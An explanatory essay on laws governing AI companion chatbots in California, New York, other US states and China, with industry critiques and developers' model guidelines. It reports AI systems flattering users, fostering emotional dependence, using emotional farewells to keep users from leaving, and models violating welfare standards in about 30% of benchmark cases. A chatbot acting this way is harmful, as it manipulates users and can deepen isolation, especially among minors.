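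Even if such reminders work, this one will miss harm that builds slowly. A teenager who talks to an AI companion for an hour every evening may never see it, even if the habit replaces time with friends. From July 2027, companies must also report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. That number can't show whether the referrals reached the right people or helped them.

People who suffer an injury because a company violated SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But the law doesn't restrict how warm a chatbot may be, so an adult who became isolated after months with a warm persona would probably have no claim under it if the company had shown the required notices and followed its crisis procedure.

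A second law, SB 1119, goes much further for under-18s. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents are suing OpenAI. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. The governor signed it on 10 September 2026.

*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires children's accounts to start with push notifications off and no memory of earlier conversations. It also limits children's use of a companion to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. For 16- and 17-year-olds, a company may turn memory on by default if it has controls that stop memory from weakening its safety measures.

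These defaults are fixed limits for a child whose parents never link an account. Many parents probably won't link one, because many people leave default settings alone, although the law requires companies to promote parental controls. The daily limit covers only one company's chatbots, so a teenager can switch to another company's after two hours. The evidence for turning memory off is weak. Memory made no difference to emotional or social health in the trials by Kirk and colleagues, though all their participants were adults.

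SB 1119 also requires companies to take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or praising the child excessively. The chatbot must not discourage breaks. An unusual and useful provision requires companies to test every two years whether children and parents can find and use the safety controls.

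A company can either determine users' ages, mainly from a signal sent by the device or app store, or give everyone the protections for children. If it gives everyone those protections, it can't relax a user's default settings until it actually knows that the user is an adult.

California may require neither SB 243's three-hour reminder nor SB 1119's new settings during the first six months of 2027. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties to known minors, including the reminder, and sets no later date for the deletion. California's laws usually take effect on the 1 January after they are signed, but most of SB 1119's replacement duties start on 1 July 2027.

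### New York turns the companion off

New York's first AI companion law requires companies to remind adults as well as children that they are talking to an AI. According to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, the reminders must come at the start of a session and every three hours after that, and the other main duty is to direct suicidal users to crisis services. JD Supra's *New York Laws "RAISE" the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* reports penalties of up to $15,000 a day for companies that don't comply.

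The second law, S9051B, regulates the chatbot's behaviour directly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, as Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The text, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists twelve categories of "unsafe" feature that companies may not offer to minors. Several cover plainly dangerous behaviour, such as promoting suicide, encouraging secrecy or producing sexually explicit material. Others describe the ordinary behaviour of a warm persona:

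- suggesting that it is human, alive or has human emotions
- implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user
- giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals
- flattering the user
- asking about the user's emotions when the user hasn't raised them
- using personal or health information that the user shared more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session

This closely matches what Kirk and colleagues call relationship-seeking. The law covers any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation, except narrow tools such as customer-service bots that can't discuss anything else. It therefore covers a general assistant that a student uses for homework.

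The restrictions also apply to users whose age the company doesn't know. A company may offer the listed features only if it has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. It can accept a user's own statement that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one way to prove age, including at least one that needs no government identity document or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the information immediately afterwards, unless another law requires the company to keep it.

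For adults in New York, a warm persona will therefore be off until they pass an age check, regardless of their risk of harm. Suppose all 1,000 users in the running example are adults, and the persona comes on automatically once they pass. If a fifth of those it would help and a fifth of those it would harm never take the check, the total falls from +910 to +728. If the check instead puts off 40% of those it would help and none of those it would harm, the total falls to +226. These figures leave out the protection of minors, which is the law's purpose.

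The law may also obstruct useful check-ins. If a company asks a 16-year-old each month about sleep and time with friends, then compares the answers with earlier ones, it is using information about wellbeing from a previous session. The company could put the questions on a separate screen outside the conversation, but it isn't clear whether that would be enough to comply.

Restricting chatbots' memory raises a similar problem. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. If a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts, the chatbot may be barred from using the earlier conversation to warn the child. The Forum also asks whether "I'm proud of you for telling me that" is encouragement or illegal flattery.

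Companies have good reason to worry about such cases because the law applies to behaviour "at any point" in an interaction and does not clearly require a pattern. The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and can ask a court to order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. California requires reasonable measures, so an occasional bad reply from a well-tested system is less likely to break its law.

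### The pattern across twelve states

By September 2026, twelve states had passed companion-chatbot laws, which Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compare in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that users are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

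Ten of the twelve added stronger protections for minors, and New York has since done the same with S9051B. These protections typically cover sexual content, rewards for continued use, emotional manipulation and parental controls. In most states they apply only when the company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. So a user of unknown age usually gets the adult version, the opposite of New York's new rule. Colorado requires companies to make a reasonable effort to estimate age, as does Georgia in some circumstances.

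The states differ in how much discretion they give companies. Connecticut forbids a company from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions, while most of the others require companies to take reasonable measures to prevent such interactions. Oregon has one of the few rules about what happens after a chatbot first shows a user crisis resources. If the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts, the company must use clinical expertise to decide how the chatbot intervenes further.

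None of the common requirements sets a default tone for adults, so in most of these states a company can turn on a warm persona for every adult if it shows the notices and handles crises. Other laws may still apply. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their general consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults.

### China regulates leaving as well as joining

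Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives an article-by-article summary of the national rules that led several Chinese companies to close their companion services. The rules cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, but not work assistants or educational tools.

In China, companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reports that children under 14 need a parent's consent to use other companion services. Companies must identify minors and put them in a separate mode with time limits and regular reminders of reality. Parents must be able to see summaries of use and block particular characters.

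Two rules for adults deal with problems that the American laws largely ignore. The first is that when a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not continue the conversation to keep them there. This would rule out the emotional farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found in five commercial apps. The second is that when a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the company must point out that the content is AI-generated and display a notice after every two hours of continuous use.

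Aiming reminders this way spares people who are doing well, but it requires companies to watch for dependence, and nobody has shown that companies can detect it reliably. The rules also require users to supply an emergency contact, whom the company must call if it detects a threat to life. That could save someone, but it could also discourage people from confiding suicidal thoughts. The fines are usually small, about $1,500 to $15,000 for serious cases, but the authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service.

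### The case against broad restrictions

Industry groups object mainly that the laws cover too much. The Business Council of New York State, in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, complained that an earlier version of New York's bill would cover tutoring tools, coding assistants and language-learning apps, none of which cause the harms at issue. CCIA, a technology trade association, asked the state in *Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379* (2026) to protect only under-13s, arguing that a 16-year-old researching a school project uses the internet differently from a 7-year-old playing games. Its proposal would have excluded teenagers, including those Adam Raine's age.

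The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, published *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Ambrose accepts that children's suicides show a need for regulation, but argues that lawmakers are copying measures that failed for social media, such as age checks for everyone, time limits and bans for all minors. Ambrose also warns against making sycophancy a scapegoat. Instead of these measures, Ambrose prefers parental controls, more research and rules aimed at documented harms, such as conversations in which a child expresses suicidal thoughts.

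Universal age checks burden every adult and force companies to collect more personal information, which is a strong objection to them. Ambrose instead proposes letting parents mark a device as a child's when they set it up, and requiring apps to check for this "child flag". But the flag is opt-in, so a child whose parents never set it would get the adult version.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are minors. If parents set the flag for 40 of them, the other 60 get the adult version, but the flag inconveniences no adults. Under New York's rule, a perfect age check would protect all 100 minors, but if 30% of adults never took it, 270 adults would get the restricted version. If each of those adults loses 2 units of benefit, New York's rule does more good only if it spares each of the 60 minors more than 9 units of harm on average. That is plausible if the feature seriously harms many children, but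 not if it harms very few.

The case against time limits is weaker than the case against age checks. Self-set limits did not make people measurably happier in the experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song. But a limit on a child's use could still protect sleep, and California's law lets parents change it.

### The case for a duty of care

A law could require companies to take reasonable care not to harm their users, instead of listing forbidden features. One earlier version of California's SB 1119 would have made companies ensure that their chatbots did not pose an "unreasonable risk" of harm to minors (CalMatters, 2026). The final law does not contain this duty.

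A duty of care suits features that help some users and harm others, because it concerns the harm itself. New York's list forbids a chatbot from remembering a child's allergy, but wouldn't cover a new harmful design until the attorney general added it. A duty of care would let the chatbot remember the allergy and require the company to deal with the new design. It also places responsibility on the company, which, unlike lawmakers, has the usage records and can run trials.

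A breach is hard to prove. A family would have to show that the chatbot made a particular child worse off, and nobody can observe how that child would have fared without it. Companies might respond to this uncertainty by excluding minors altogether. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) reports that the governor vetoed an earlier, broader bill, AB 1064, in 2025 out of concern that its restrictions could amount to a total ban on minors using chatbots.

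SB 1119 takes an intermediate approach. Before releasing a new or substantially changed AI companion, a company must assess the risks to children and reasonably reduce any it identifies. This gives companies an incentive to identify few risks. Independent audits are meant to counter that, but the first are not due until 2029, and companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Requiring companies to also reduce risks they should have found would remove the incentive to overlook them.

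### What developers tell their models

Most American laws let companies decide how to treat adults, so developers' own rules matter more for adults. The constitution Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026 sets a few absolute limits and treats most other behaviour as a default, which is on or off until someone changes it. Businesses that build products on Claude can adjust the defaults within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust them further within the limits the business sets.

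For example, a user can ask Claude for harsh feedback, or ask it to stop suggesting professional help when discussing personal problems. The second request works only if there are no signs of risk. A business can give Claude a different name and personality, but Claude may not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. Anthropic also tells Claude to be more careful with requests to loosen a default than with requests to tighten one. This makes the cautious setting easier to reach, which is sensible if too much caution usually does less harm than too little.

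The constitution's test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who wants working code may be happy never to learn how to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. This test is close to the best account of a user's welfare, which is the user's own judgment on reflection. Both have the same weakness, because a model can judge what someone would endorse only from what it has been told, and a user who has gradually stopped seeing friends may not mention it.

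OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks instructions by authority. Businesses or users can change some rules but not others. Guidelines rank lowest, and the model can set them aside when the context suggests the user wants something else. Under the spec, models should avoid sycophancy. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on supporting people's ties to the wider world, which discourages replies that could increase isolation or emotional reliance on the model. Two months later, it added stricter principles for teenagers, including one against immersive romantic role-play.

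Both documents govern how a model should behave but don't specify which persona a product starts with, which is a product setting like ChatGPT's Warmth menu. Companies can also change these documents whenever they like, and users generally can't sue over a model's failure to follow them.

### Do models follow the rules?

Models often fall short of such standards in tests. The EUDAIMONIA benchmark (2026) covered 22 models and reported violation rates of around 30%. The rate in ordinary conversations may differ, because a benchmark's result depends on which conversations its designers chose. But the reported rates are too high for a company to assume that writing a rule is enough to make a model follow it.

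A reply can also look safe in a test but be unsafe for the person who receives it. In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (2025), Kempermann and colleagues collected advice on health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Evaluators who knew the user's circumstances and evaluators who didn't rated the same replies for safety. For highly vulnerable users, the average score was 5 out of 7 from evaluators who didn't know the circumstances and 3 from those who did.

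The chatbot's replies were not significantly safer when the researchers added the personal details that people said they would normally disclose. To find out whether its default suits vulnerable users, a company therefore has to test it on realistic profiles of them and give the evaluators information that the model may never receive.
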